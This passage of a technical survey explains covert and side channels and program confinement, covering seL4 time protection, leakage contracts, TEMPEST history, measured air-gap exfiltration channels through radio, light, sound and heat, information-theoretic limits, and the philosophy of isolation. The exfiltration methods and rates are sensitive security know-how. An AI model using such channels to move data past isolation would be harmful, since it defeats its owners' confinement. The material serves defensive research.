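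The argument from shared resources is only about efficiency. The covert channel through Gray's bus has no capacity when the shares are fixed, and Proctor and Neumann had already argued for designs that avoid such channels through static allocation. Where a bus can't be divided, the National Computer Security Center suggests letting programs run at the same time only if they have the same secrecy level, since they can then signal to one another through the bus without breaking any rule. But if all the waiting programs have different levels, only one processor can work at a time.

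## Attempts to close channels completely

Steven Lipner, who proposed closing storage channels with access rules, also suggested a scheme for closing the remaining channels in *Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). He traced these channels to the way a program and its author perceive time. He thought that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook's 2007 lecture slides, *Confinement*).

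### Taking away the clock

In Wray's model, a receiver detects a delay by comparing two series of events. Fuzzy time makes this comparison less precise. A system can prevent it entirely by giving the program a virtual clock that advances only as the program does its own work, for example by one tick per instruction.

If Mullen's receiver on Multics had only such a clock, it couldn't tell whether the sender had read a page. Reading a page from disk takes many milliseconds longer than reading one already in memory, but the system suspends the program and stops its virtual clock during the wait. The program therefore counts the same number of ticks in either case.

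A program can also make its own clock by counting in a second thread, so the system has to make execution deterministic, meaning that a program's inputs determine its results no matter how fast each part runs. The system must set in advance when one thread can see what another has done, and deliver messages from devices at fixed points in virtual time.

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, give Determinator, a system designed for cloud computing, as an example of this approach. They also describe StopWatch, which runs three copies of a system and releases each event at the median of their times. Suppose the copies run beside different neighbours and would finish after 10, 11 and 12 milliseconds. If a neighbour delays the second copy to 40 milliseconds, the median moves only from 11 to 12. The neighbour can still shift the result, but only within the range set by the other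 two copies.

Ge and colleagues considered StopWatch effective but very slow. They thought withholding real time was infeasible except in extremely constrained settings. Many ordinary programs need a real clock, for instance to play a video or to drop a network connection that has stopped responding.

Virtual time also does not affect an observer outside the machine. Lipner's description covers how both the program and its author perceive time, but the author may be able to time the program's answers with a watch. If the program answers quickly to send a 0 and slowly to send a 1, its author can read the message even though the program has no clock.

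In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray discuss this problem for a component that encrypts a web server's secrets and passes the result to the network. They propose releasing each message at a time fixed beforehand. If encryption takes between 2 and 9 milliseconds, for example, the system could send every message after 10. While it waits, it can run another program that handles the same secrets, provided it stops that program early enough to meet the deadline. The designer has to choose a delay longer than the encryption can ever take. A hostile program could overrun on purpose, so the system would also have to send something at the set time even if the program had not finished.

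### A processor for each secrecy level

Two programs can't signal through a processor they don't share. Proctor and Neumann based their 1992 design on this, after arguing that researchers had resigned themselves to covert channels too easily.

They rejected the common assumption that a slow enough channel is acceptable. A channel that leaks a millionth of a bit per second can still reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days, and they doubted that many security officers worry only about how quickly their data leak. They allowed some exceptions, such as tactical data that stop being secret before a slow channel can deliver them. They also suspected that developers assumed any channel too hard to close must be too hard to exploit, but left this unstated because it is plainly wrong.

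Proctor and Neumann also argued that, among practical systems with several secrecy levels, only those whose levels share a general-purpose processor must have covert channels. To make such a processor safe, a designer would have to allocate its time, memory, bus and every kernel table without responding to demand. Static allocation might achieve this, but the shared processor would then be hardly more efficient than several separate ones, and processors were getting cheaper. They therefore proposed giving each level its own processor.

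Separate machines would be inconvenient, because people working on secret data often need to consult less secret data. In Proctor and Neumann's design, the machines share special disk drives. Each machine can read data at its own security level or below, but write only at its own level. On an ordinary disk, a secret machine could still signal to a public machine by keeping the drive busy and making the public machine wait.

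To prevent this, the drive divides time into fixed periods and assigns each one to a level. In a public period, it serves public requests until there are none left, then lets the secret level use the remaining time. A public request that arrives after this must wait for a later period, even if the secret level isn't using the drive. Before the period ends, the drive moves its arm to a position set by the schedule, and refuses any request that would leave too little time to do so. The next period therefore starts the same way whatever the secret machine did.

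In this design, a public machine can't find out whether a secret one has received its data, and a person has to take part in every release of data to a lower level. An organization with hundreds of levels also couldn't afford separate processors for each. Proctor and Neumann suggested that one processor could handle all the levels that exactly the same people are cleared to read, since a leak between those levels wouldn't expose data to anyone else.

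Rushby and Randell, in *A Distributed Secure System* (1983), had already designed a network of ordinary Unix machines, each dedicated to one level. They explained why a one-way cable would not be enough. Besides the problem of acknowledgements, which the pump later addressed, a TOP SECRET machine can't request a file from a SECRET one, because the request would carry information downwards. In their design, the SECRET machine publishes files to a trusted store, and the TOP SECRET machine fetches them from there. The prototype they were building would not have closed every channel. A hostile machine could signal to a wiretapper through the lengths and destinations of its encrypted messages, and they aimed only to reduce that channel's rate.

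In 1992 nobody had tried to build the kind of disk drive that Proctor and Neumann proposed, and they were not certain that it would be free of covert channels. They acknowledged that their proposal departed radically from most research, which concentrated on shared processors. The standards of the time probably gave manufacturers little reason to change, since none required a system to avoid all covert channels.

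### Time protection in seL4

Cloud companies now commonly run different customers' programs on one processor, and web browsers run code from every site a user visits. Ge and colleagues therefore proposed time protection, a set of operating-system mechanisms that stop one program from affecting the timing another observes through shared hardware. They added it to seL4, a small kernel that already had a machine-checked proof that programs cannot use any state the kernel touches as a storage channel.

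Time protection separates domains, which are groups of programs that may communicate freely among themselves. The kernel enforces this separation without help from the programs, because one of them may be hostile.

The kernel first divides whatever it can between the domains. In a large cache, the physical address of an item determines where the cache can keep its copy, and the kernel controls which pages of physical memory each program gets. It can therefore sort pages into groups, called colours, such that pages of different colours never compete for the same part of the cache. The number of colours is

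colours = cache size / (associativity × page size)

Associativity is the number of places in the cache where a given item can go. The x86 processor that Ge and colleagues tested has a 256 KB second-level (L2) cache with an associativity of 8. With 4 KB pages, this gives eight colours, so each of two domains can have four. The faster first-level (L1) data cache holds 32 KB. By the same formula, it has only one colour, so the kernel can't divide it between domains.

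The kernel instead flushes, or clears, the L1 caches whenever it switches between domains. It also flushes everything else inside the processor core that depends on past activity, such as the branch predictor. Flushing works only if the domains take turns, so on processors that can run two programs on one core at the same time, both programs must belong to the same domain.

The kernel's own code also leaves traces in the cache. Ge and colleagues showed this with a sender and a receiver whose memory had different colours. Every 2 milliseconds, the sender either made one of three system calls or did nothing, and the receiver checked the part of the cache that the kernel uses for those calls. The channel carried 395 bits per second. To close it, the researchers gave each domain its own copy of the kernel in memory of its own colours. The copies share only a few items, such as the scheduler's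 queues.

When a domain's turn ends, the kernel hands over the core as follows:

1. It blocks the old domain's interrupts, which are signals from devices and timers.
2. It switches to the new domain's copy of the kernel.
3. It unblocks the new domain's interrupts.
4. It flushes the state inside the core.
5. It reads all the shared kernel data, so that they are in the cache whatever the old domain did.
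6. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the turn ended.
7. It sets the timer for the next turn and starts the new domain's program.

The wait is necessary because flushing takes longer if the old domain has changed a lot of data in the cache, which the processor must write back to memory. On the Arm processor, a sender could use this delay to transmit about 1.4 bits per turn. Blocking interrupts closes another channel, in which the sender sets a timer to interrupt the receiver during its turn.

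### What still leaked

Ge and colleagues tested each channel by sending many random symbols, recording the receiver's timings and estimating the mutual information between the two. Because chance alone can make this estimate positive, they also shuffled the timings 100 times to break any connection with the symbols. They used the shuffled data to calculate the highest estimate consistent with no leak. The table gives some of their results in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per symbol.

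| Processor and channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Limit consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x86, L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| x86, L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, L1 data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, L2 cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, branch target buffer | 7.5 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

Time protection did not close the L2 channel on x86. Ge and colleagues blamed the prefetcher, which loads data it predicts a program will need. The kernel couldn't reset the prefetcher's state. When they turned off the data prefetcher, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the limit of 4.1 for that test. The x86 processor also had no instruction that flushes only the L1 instruction cache, so the kernel had to push out the old contents by jumping through a block of its own code. This method relies on undocumented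 details of how the cache replaces items.

The Arm results are all consistent with no leak, but some are weak evidence. The branch target buffer, which records where recent jumps led, leaked only 7.5 millibits without protection. The test with protection was so noisy that it could not have detected a leak ten times that size.

Ge and colleagues treated any channel that leaked less than 1 millibit per symbol as closed or negligible. With separate kernels, the measured leak through the system-call channel on x86 fell from 790 millibits to 0.6, but only values up to 0.1 were consistent with no leak. If the leak is real and the sender still transmits a symbol every 2 milliseconds, the channel carries 0.3 bits per second, enough to leak a 512-bit key in less than half an hour.

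The measured overhead was small. Switching domains took about 30 microseconds on either processor, compared with 271 on x86 and 414 on Arm when the kernel flushed every cache. Turns typically last at least 10 milliseconds, so switching takes a fraction of one per cent of the time. Under full protection on x86, a benchmark program ran 5.5% slower with half the cache and 0.4% slower with three quarters of it. One program on Arm ran 2% faster because the attacker could no longer displace its data from the cache. Passing messages between programs took about 14% longer on Arm and hardly any longer on x86.

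These figures make Lipner's estimate look too pessimistic, but they leave out a large loss of processing capacity. To confine a hostile program, Ge and colleagues assume that only one domain runs on the machine at a time, because programs on different cores could signal through the memory bus. A domain with a single-threaded program would leave three cores of a four-core processor idle. Cloud companies couldn't accept this, so for them Ge and colleagues aimed only to stop side channels. A hostile program in a customer's virtual machine can send data out over the network anyway.

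### Turning time into storage

Proving that time protection works might seem to require the exact duration of every instruction, which manufacturers don't publish. Heiser and colleagues found a way round this. Let *s* be all the hardware state that affects how long an instruction takes, and let *f* be the unknown rule that determines the time:

time = *f*(*s*)

If execution time is a function *f*(*s*) of the machine's state *s*, a secret that can't change *s* can't change the time either, whatever *f* is. So it is enough to prove that no domain can alter the state that another domain's timing depends on. The existing methods for seL4 can handle this proof because it concerns storage. The argument assumes that the kernel can divide or flush every part of *s*, that the hardware does both correctly, and that nothing outside *s* affects the time.

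Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, developed this idea into a machine-checked theorem. Their main difficulty was that a processor can reorder its memory accesses, so nobody can predict the exact sequence. They replaced the sequence with the set of all addresses the kernel might access while working for a domain, and proved their result for every sequence within that set. The set can safely include addresses the kernel never accesses, as long as they all belong to the running domain.

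The theorem requires the kernel to stay within these sets, carry out each switch correctly and already protect confidentiality in the older sense, which ignores timing. It also places requirements on the hardware. For example, the order of memory accesses must depend only on state that the running domain can already observe, and a flush must have a known maximum duration. Under these conditions, no other domain's secret can reach any hardware state that the running domain can observe, including the clock.

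While preparing the proof, Buckley and colleagues found a mistake in the original design. The kernel was supposed to put its shared data into a predictable state by reading them into the cache at each switch. But the effect of a read depends on the cache's replacement policy, which manufacturers rarely disclose. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary reads and writes could reliably produce a predictable state. They avoided the problem by giving each domain its own copy of nearly all the shared data. The one item still shared records which domain runs next, and the kernel always accesses it in the same way.

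They tested their kernel on a processor core that uses RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can implement. Nils Wistoff and colleagues had added an instruction to this core that resets all its hidden state and then waits until a set time. The instruction increased the size of the circuit by 0.4% and took no longer than flushing the L1 data cache. When two domains shared a kernel, a system-call channel leaked 9.6 millibits per symbol. With separate kernels, the estimated leak was 0.1 millibits per symbol, no higher than chance would produce.

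In 2023 the theorem did not yet cover the C code that seL4 runs, because Buckley and colleagues had made little progress on repairing the proofs that connect their abstract description of the kernel to that code. The theorem was also limited to a single core and to domains that never communicate. If domain A may send messages to domain B but not receive any, the kernel has to write each message into B's memory. How long this takes depends on what B has in the cache, so A learns something about B. The pump was designed to reduce this same problem, which Buckley and colleagues left for later work.

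### Contracts for hardware

An instruction set specifies what each instruction computes but not what its timing may reveal. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, explains how to add this information with a leakage contract, which lists the data an observer might learn from each instruction's execution. If a processor divides by 0 or 1 in one cycle and by any other number in 32 cycles, its contract must state that a division reveals whether the divisor is 0 or 1.

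The contract plays the same role as the model in Oleksenko and colleagues' tests. If the contract lists the same leaks for two runs, the runs must look the same to an attacker. Dividing by 7 and dividing by 42 must therefore take the same time, but dividing by 0 may take a different time. A programmer who keeps secrets out of everything the contract lists can then be sure that the secrets don't leak, without knowing how the processor works inside.

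Researchers have verified such contracts for several small open-source processors. Commercial processors are too complex for current verification methods, and their makers keep the designs secret. Open instruction sets alone don't solve this. Austa, Mühlberg and Dricot (2025), in *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors*, tested three commercial RISC-V cores and found that one, the C910, had more distinct kinds of timing difference than the other two, which suggests more ways to leak.

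In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) proved that the cycle-by-cycle timing of a processor with branch prediction and interrupts depends only on what its contract allows. The instruction set leaves some choices open, such as whether to handle an interrupt immediately or a few instructions later. A processor that chose according to a secret bit would still follow the instruction set but would leak the bit. Lau and colleagues therefore require that public information alone determine such choices. They combined their proof with an automatic check of an encryption program to get a single theorem covering both hardware and software. The processor uses a minimal instruction set and runs one thread.

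*SCHERI* (2026) applies a similar policy to CHERI, a design in which the hardware checks every memory access against a permission that programs can't forge. CHERI alone doesn't prevent leaks through speculation, in which a processor starts executing instructions before it knows whether the program needs them. *SCHERI* also covers secrets that a program has permission to read but might reveal through timing.

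A leakage contract protects an honest program from eavesdroppers, but it does not confine a hostile one, which can still signal through the memory addresses that most contracts allow to leak. Time protection is better suited to confinement because it restricts every program, whatever its code does.

A leakage contract could still help if the system refused to run any program that failed an automatic check like the one in *Granite*. Lampson would have allowed this, since he didn't require every program to keep working. The customer wouldn't need to read the code herself. But all her data would count as secret, so a tax program couldn't choose its next instruction based on her income. It would have to calculate the tax for every band and select the right result by arithmetic. The system would still have to mask the bill.

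These proofs can show that a leak is exactly zero, whereas a measurement can show only that it is too small to detect. But the result covers only information that flows through the modelled state, on hardware that satisfies its contract. Heiser and colleagues, Buckley and colleagues, Lau and colleagues and *SCHERI* all leave leaks through power consumption out of scope. Reineke mentions one project that verified a contract for power, on a small core called Ibex. On any other processor, information may still leak through the current the chip draws, even if a proof shows that the channel is closed.

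## Physical leaks through walls, air and heat

Even if each secrecy level has its own computer, as Proctor and Neumann proposed, the computers still share a building. They draw current from the same mains and warm the same air, and their circuits give off radio waves that pass through walls. Even an air-gapped computer, which has no connection to any outside network, shares mains power and air with the people next door, and its radio waves can reach them.

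### The discovery of TEMPEST

American engineers came across the problem during the Second World War, according to *TEMPEST*, a secret US National Security Agency (NSA) article that was later declassified in part. The Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer, which combined each character of a message with one from a key tape. In 1943 a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed that each time a mixer stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab. He examined the spikes and found that he could read the message from them.

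The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up their equipment in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour and recovered about 75% of the text within another three or four hours.

The engineers hadn't broken the cipher. If a key tape is random and nobody uses it twice, the enciphered text reveals nothing about the message except its length. That guarantee applies to the text the machine sends, not to physical signals from its relays.

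Within about six months Bell Labs had found that the signals escaped as radio waves, as currents along power and signal lines, and as magnetic fields. It suggested shielding the machine, filtering its wires, or hiding the signals under other electrical noise. NSA calls this last measure "masking", but Lampson uses that word for fixing the signal in advance.

Bell then built a shielded and filtered mixer. To contain the signals, the engineers had to enclose the machine almost completely, which trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach. The Signal Corps rejected the new mixer and instead told commanders to guard a zone about 100 feet across.

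Most of the people involved left after the war, and the problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the signal line of the same kind of mixer, a quarter of a mile away. NSA's engineers then examined their other cipher machines and found that every one radiated. In rotor machines, the power-line voltage also varied with the number of rotors moving.

Sound also leaked information. Boak (1973), in lectures on the history of US communications security, described a test in which each key of a cipher machine's keyboard had its own recognizable sound. The machine stood a few feet from a telephone handset, and engineers recorded it from another handset about 25 miles away. But a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoiled a recording. Soundproofing a room with ordinary acoustic tiles made eavesdropping inside it easier, because the tiles removed echoes.

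### Where the control zone ends

Under a policy of the early 1950s, US signals intelligence stations had to control the area within 200 feet, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that the signals overlapped, or apply for a waiver.

The zone works because a signal weakens with distance and background noise generally does not. In open space, the power that reaches a radio receiver falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver at 200 feet gets a quarter of what it would get at 100 feet. Far enough away, the signal is too weak to distinguish from the noise. According to Boak, even strong magnetic fields disappear within about 30 feet. Signals in wires can travel a mile or more, so a zone needs filters on its wires as well as guards.

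NSA describes the 200-foot figure as "quite arbitrary". Nobody had measured where interception became impractical. The agency chose the largest zone it thought most stations could maintain, knowing that eavesdropping from that distance would be very difficult with the instruments of the time.

In 1958 the US military reversed the procedure by fixing the distance first and then requiring engineers to make the signal undetectable beyond it. It chose 50 feet, which Boak also calls somewhat arbitrary, and adopted a test standard for equipment. If a machine's emissions exceeded certain curves, testers assumed that an eavesdropper could detect them beyond 50 feet and that the machine needed more suppression.

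Some machines far exceeded the limit. In field tests, engineers could read the Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter, from as far away as 3,200 feet. In 1956, the Naval Research Laboratory had found that it could weaken signals at the source by running critical components at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120. Emissions that had in theory been readable half a mile away were then undetectable beyond 20 feet. But operators feared that low voltages would make the equipment unreliable, and almost all installations went without full suppression.

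Only shielded rooms gave complete protection against a nearby eavesdropper. NSA paid $134,000 for one. The Navy had one of similar size for its computers, but Boak noted that it left the door open most of the time.

The US government still defines the control zone by what an eavesdropper can do. NIST defines *inspectable space* as the space around equipment within which exploiting emissions is not considered practical, or within which someone has legal authority to find and remove an eavesdropping device. The definition doesn't mention the machine's case. The zone's outer limit depends on physics, who controls the surrounding land, and the eavesdropper's equipment. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* notes that only well-funded spies could once afford the signal processing needed to read text from a modern screen at a distance, but that amateurs can now obtain it.

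### Measurements across air gaps

The wartime mixer leaked by accident, but a hostile program can send stronger and clearer signals by deliberately controlling the machine's components. In most published tests, researchers install such a program on an air-gapped computer and measure how fast a receiver can collect data.

The table draws on four papers. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) and *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compare their own channels with earlier ones. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) surveys the field by carrier, and *LED-it-GO* (2017) describes a fast channel that uses a hard drive's activity light.

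| Carrier | Channel and source of the signal | Year | Rate | Distance or receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | AirHopper, video cable | 2014 | 100–480 bits/s | 7–22 m |
| Radio | GSMem, memory bus | 2015 | 100–1,000 bits/s | 1–5.5 m |
| Radio | TEMPEST-LoRa, video cable | 2025 | up to 21,600 bits/s | up to 87.5 m, at a lower rate |
| Magnetic field | MAGNETO, processor | 2021 | up to 5 bits/s | nearby phone |
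| Sound | MOSQUITO, speakers | 2018 | 10–166 bits/s | another computer's speakers or headphones |
| Sound | CASPER, internal speaker | 2023 | up to 20 bits/s | microphone |
| Light | LED-it-GO, hard-drive light | 2017 | up to 4,000 bits/s | camera or light sensor in view |
| Heat | BitWhisper, processor | 2015 | 1–8 bits/hour | adjacent computer |
| Mains current | PowerHammer, processor | 2019 | 10 or 1,000 bits/s | sensor on the power line |
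| USB power | SPECTER, USB port | 2026 | 0.2–1 bit/s | charging phone or an observer |

At these rates, a program could leak a 512-bit key through the hard-drive light in about an eighth of a second, but would need between 64 hours and three weeks to leak it through heat.

Radio channels trade speed for distance. Sun and colleagues list one that carries 100,000 to 300,000 bits per second but only within 3 metres, and another that reaches up to 137 metres but carries at most 14 bits per second. For their own channel, they made a video cable emit signals in the format of LoRa, a radio standard that many environmental sensors and tracking devices use. An ordinary LoRa receiver could then pick up the data, even with the computer's monitor switched off. A spy might therefore be able to use a receiver that somebody else has already installed nearby.

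Slowly changing magnetic fields can pass through a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. Guri describes two channels that use such fields from a processor. The fields fade quickly with distance, so the receiver has to be close.

In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) tested a smartwatch as a receiver for sound too high for people to hear. A computer's speaker sent one tone for a 0 and another for a 1. In the basic set-up, each tone lasted 50 milliseconds, which gives 20 bits per second. The wearer's body absorbs some of the sound, and the watch moves with the wrist, but people may wear a watch into a room without anyone thinking of it as a microphone.

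An optical channel needs only a slight change in brightness. In *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026), a lamp sent the two-letter message "hi" to a camera by switching between two brightness levels. The camera read 97.9% of the signals correctly when the levels were 80 units apart on the lamp's dimming scale, and 96.2% when they were 2 units apart. When the levels were the same, accuracy fell to 54.9%, close to guessing. Each figure comes from only one or two runs. The channel controls the lamp over the network, so it leaves the monitored computer untouched.

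Most of these channels are seriously limited because the attacker must first get a program onto the isolated computer. Choi and colleagues also assume that this program has administrator privileges. Their signals can make a phone or mouse visibly stop and start, and they received the radio version only with an antenna touching the USB cable. Guri's smartwatch attack requires infecting the watch as well as the computer.

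Attackers have infected isolated networks. Guri's survey cites a count of more than 17 malicious programs built for this purpose, and describes several that spread or carried data on USB drives, which hold far more than any channel in the table could send in a day. The experiments are good evidence that a hostile program can leak data through walls and air, but not that spies often use this method.

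Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, needed no malicious program. They aimed radio waves at ordinary devices and listened to what came back. Sound signals inside a headphone circuit change too slowly to radiate well from such short wires. But components such as amplifiers do not respond in exact proportion to their input. If a secret signal *s* and an injected radio wave *c* enter one together, its output includes a small part proportional to

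(*s* + *c*)² = *s*² + *c*² + 2*sc*

The last term is the radio wave, whose strength now varies with the secret. Its frequency is roughly that of the injected wave, and the device's wiring radiates well at that frequency. Yan and colleagues recovered intelligible headphone audio from up to 30 metres away. Without the injected wave, they found no trace of the secrets at any frequency up to 2 gigahertz. The attacker has to know the model of the device and practise on a similar one. Even so, a passive test of a machine's emissions can miss a leak that appears only when someone outside supplies the energy.

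### How much a faint signal can carry

Engineers measure in decibels how much shielding reduces the power that escapes. Every 10 decibels divides the power by ten, so 100 decibels leaves one part in ten billion.

Shannon's theory limits what the remaining power can carry. Matter at any temperature above absolute zero produces random electrical noise. A receiver listening to a band of frequencies B hertz wide picks up noise with a power of *k*TB, where T is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the signal arrives with power P, the capacity is

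C = B log₂(1 + P/(*k*TB))

A wider band lets in more noise but also gives the sender more room. As the band widens, the capacity rises towards a limit that it never exceeds:

C ≤ P/(*k*T ln 2)

Each bit therefore requires at least *k*T ln 2 joules of received energy, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K (27°C). Suppose a machine emits 1 milliwatt that varies with its data.

| Reduction | Power at the receiver | Highest rate in principle |
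|---|---|---|
| 100 decibels | 10⁻¹³ watts | 35 million bits per second |
| 150 decibels | 10⁻¹⁸ watts | 350 bits per second |
| 200 decibels | 10⁻²³ watts | one bit in about 5 minutes |
| 250 decibels | 10⁻²⁸ watts | one bit in about 11 months |

No finite amount of shielding reduces the theoretical limit on the leak rate to zero. If shielding cut the signal by 200 decibels, the limit would still allow a 512-bit key to leak in about 41 hours.

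Real eavesdroppers do far worse, because the limit assumes that the sender can use an unlimited range of frequencies and a perfect code, and that the receiver knows the code, stays in step with the sender and can wait as long as necessary. It also assumes that heat is the only source of noise. Limiting the band to 1 megahertz reduces the capacity after a cut of 100 decibels from 35 million bits per second to 4.7 million. If other electronics also make the background a hundred times noisier, the capacity falls to about 310,000 bits per second. After a cut of 200 decibels, the extra noise alone raises the time per bit from five minutes to eight hours. A machine that isn't designed to leak doesn't encode its secrets for an eavesdropper, so a side channel usually carries much less than a covert channel of the same power.

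Two of the assumptions can fail in the attacker's favour. A receiver with a noise temperature below 300 K can collect more bits from the same power. The machine also doesn't always determine P, since an attacker like the one in Yan and colleagues' experiments can increase it by transmitting more strongly.

### Why heat has to leave

A designer can add more shielding against radio waves, but can't seal in heat for long. A processor turns nearly all the electrical energy it uses into heat. If a 10-watt processor sat in a perfectly insulated case, and the whole package had the heat capacity of a kilogram of aluminium, it would warm by about 40 degrees Celsius an hour and soon have to stop. Bell's enclosed mixer had a milder version of this problem.

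More efficient circuits would heat up more slowly, but any computer that erases information must release some heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *k*T ln 2 joules. Before the erasure, the memory cell may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is always in the same one. The basic laws of physics don't allow two different states of the world to merge into one, so the difference has to survive in the motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. Sending a bit through thermal noise takes the same minimum energy.

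Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, so it normally erases one customer's data before the next call. Erasing a 10,000-bit record must produce heat, but the minimum is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, far less than any ordinary chip produces. A computer could in principle avoid most erasure by copying out its answer and then running every step backwards, but ordinary processors don't work this way.

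A machine must release heat, but the heat carries no information about the machine's data if it leaves at the same rate whatever the data are. In practice, the rate often varies with the data. seL4 flushes caches between domains to remove traces of the previous program, but the chip is still warm from that program's work. *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* (2025) reports experiments in which programs signalled through the temperature of processor cores at up to 12.5 bits per second, on systems that strictly separated them in both space and time.

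An operating system can hide its temperature readings from programs, but this is not enough, according to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks. A hot processor slows down to avoid damage, so a program can infer the heat from the processor's speed. Designers can't remove this slowdown without endangering the chip.

### Constant power as masking

Lampson's rule of masking suggests a remedy for leaks through both heat and current, which is to have someone other than the confined program decide how much power the machine draws. Suppose a processor uses between 2 and 10 watts, depending on its work. A controller could run a dummy circuit that uses the rest, so that the total is always 10 watts, much as Lampson's supervisor keeps a disk busy with spurious requests. A meter on the power line would then show the same reading whatever the program did, but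 the owner would have to pay for 10 watts and remove 10 watts of heat all the time.

A teletypewriter character has five elements, each on or off. Relays that operated one after another produced five small spikes. By 1955, NSA's engineers had tried making all the relays operate at once, which produced a single spike, but its height varied with the character, and analysts could still read the text quickly. If the height reveals only how many of the five elements are on, and all 32 combinations are equally likely, it gives away about 2.2 of the 5 bits. Ordinary text is more predictable than that, so an analyst can guess much of the rest.

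They also tried a "balanced" system with ten wires, meant to make every character's signal look the same. Presumably each element had two wires, exactly one of which carried a pulse, so every character produced five pulses. NSA's engineers found this balance impractical to achieve and maintain. Boak explains that five copies of the same machine may radiate differently, and that one machine's radiation can change from day to day with humidity and wear.

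If the two wires in a balanced pair differ by 1%, the part of the signal that depends on the data falls to 1% of its original amplitude and a ten-thousandth of its power, a reduction of 40 decibels. Masking in a physical machine would be exact only if the components matched exactly. In software, a supervisor can copy a file or fix the length of a turn without any such error, at least in the model that a proof uses. Some cryptography tolerates a limited leak, so it doesn't need a perfect match.

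### Is any system truly isolated?

In *Isolation and folk physics*, philosopher Adam Elga considers a rock on a desk. People predict its behavior from its own properties and from obvious disturbances, such as a push. But Elga points out that under fundamental physics, an exact prediction for even the next twentieth of a second would require knowing the present state of the entire Earth. He asks why people can nevertheless treat so many objects as isolated.

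Physics provides one exact seal, but it is temporary. If no influence travels faster than light, nothing happening on the sun now can affect a rock on Earth in the next ten seconds, because light from the sun takes about eight minutes to arrive. The seal is briefer over shorter distances. For an eavesdropper 10 metres from a computer, it lasts 33 nanoseconds, or about 100 cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor.

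Once that time has passed, no wall gives complete isolation, because nothing shields against gravity. A metal case can block an electric field because charges come in two kinds, which rearrange themselves in the metal until their own field cancels the one outside. Mass comes in only one kind and always attracts, so no material can cancel its pull this way. If a 10-gram part inside a computer moves by a centimetre, its pull on a sensor a metre away changes by roughly a thousandth of a trillionth of the Earth's gravity. A thicker wall wouldn't remove this minute effect. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Elga notes that, strictly speaking, the law never applies to a system of reasonable size, because gravity keeps any such system from being isolated.

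Quantum physics offers a more sensitive test. An object can be in a superposition of two places only as long as nothing outside it records which place it is in. Every air molecule or particle of light that bounces off the object carries away such a record, and this destroys the superposition, a process that physicists call decoherence. A standard estimate, due to the physicist Wojciech Zurek, gives the time it takes as

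*t* = *τ* × (*λ*/Δ*x*)²

Here Δ*x* is the distance between the two places, *τ* is the time the object takes to lose its energy of motion to its surroundings, and *λ* is a length that depends on the object's mass and temperature. For a one-gram object at 300 K and places a centimetre apart, the squared factor is about 10⁻⁴¹. Even if isolation made *τ* as long as the age of the universe, the superposition would last less than 10⁻²³ seconds. Information about an everyday object's position therefore escapes almost instantly.

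Elga gives two reasons why the rock is still predictable in practice. Forces from distant things are either tiny or nearly constant, and tiny differences in force are very unlikely to change the rough behaviour of something like a rock, although they do change the paths of its molecules. He allows for exceptions that respond to one particular kind of distant influence, such as a light detector or a spy's laser that picks up speech from the vibrations of a window, and a covert channel needs a receiver of this kind.

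Other objects respond to nearly everything. Elga imagines a "Brownian amplifier", a device containing a speck of dust that floats in a sealed glass container. Every ten minutes it whistles if the speck last moved left and beeps if it moved right. Air molecules jostle the speck, and their collisions magnify the smallest disturbance. If someone moved a one-pound rock on the moon by a foot, the device would very soon produce a completely different sequence of sounds.

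Someone on the moon could not, in practice, use the rock to send a message, because whether a particular movement leads to a beep or a whistle depends on the exact positions and speeds of countless molecules, which nobody can measure. To anyone on Earth, the sounds are about half beeps and half whistles wherever the rock is. Elga argues that a gambler betting on the next sound is extremely unlikely to beat chance with any rule based on conditions that people can detect.

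The molecules play the same role as the unpredictable third user of Millen's two-state machine. The moon rock affects the sounds, but the mutual information between its position and what a listener hears is practically zero. Repeating the signal doesn't help, because the same movement may cause a beep one time and a whistle the next. The spikes from Bell's mixer were also faint, but a given character affected them consistently, so engineers could learn to read them.

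Elga's conclusion depends on what creatures like us can measure. An observer who knew the state of every molecule could in principle work out from the sounds whether the rock had moved. Elga's less extreme example is roulette in 1970s casinos. Most players could do no better than treat the wheels as random, but measuring the initial speeds of the wheel and ball gave significant information about which quarter of the wheel the ball would land in. Some gamblers tried to win money this way in Las Vegas.

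## Agent boundaries defined by infiltration and exfiltration

The lack of true isolation that Elga describes is also a problem for theories of agency, because many of them start by assuming an agent that is separate from the world and exchanges only actions and observations with it.

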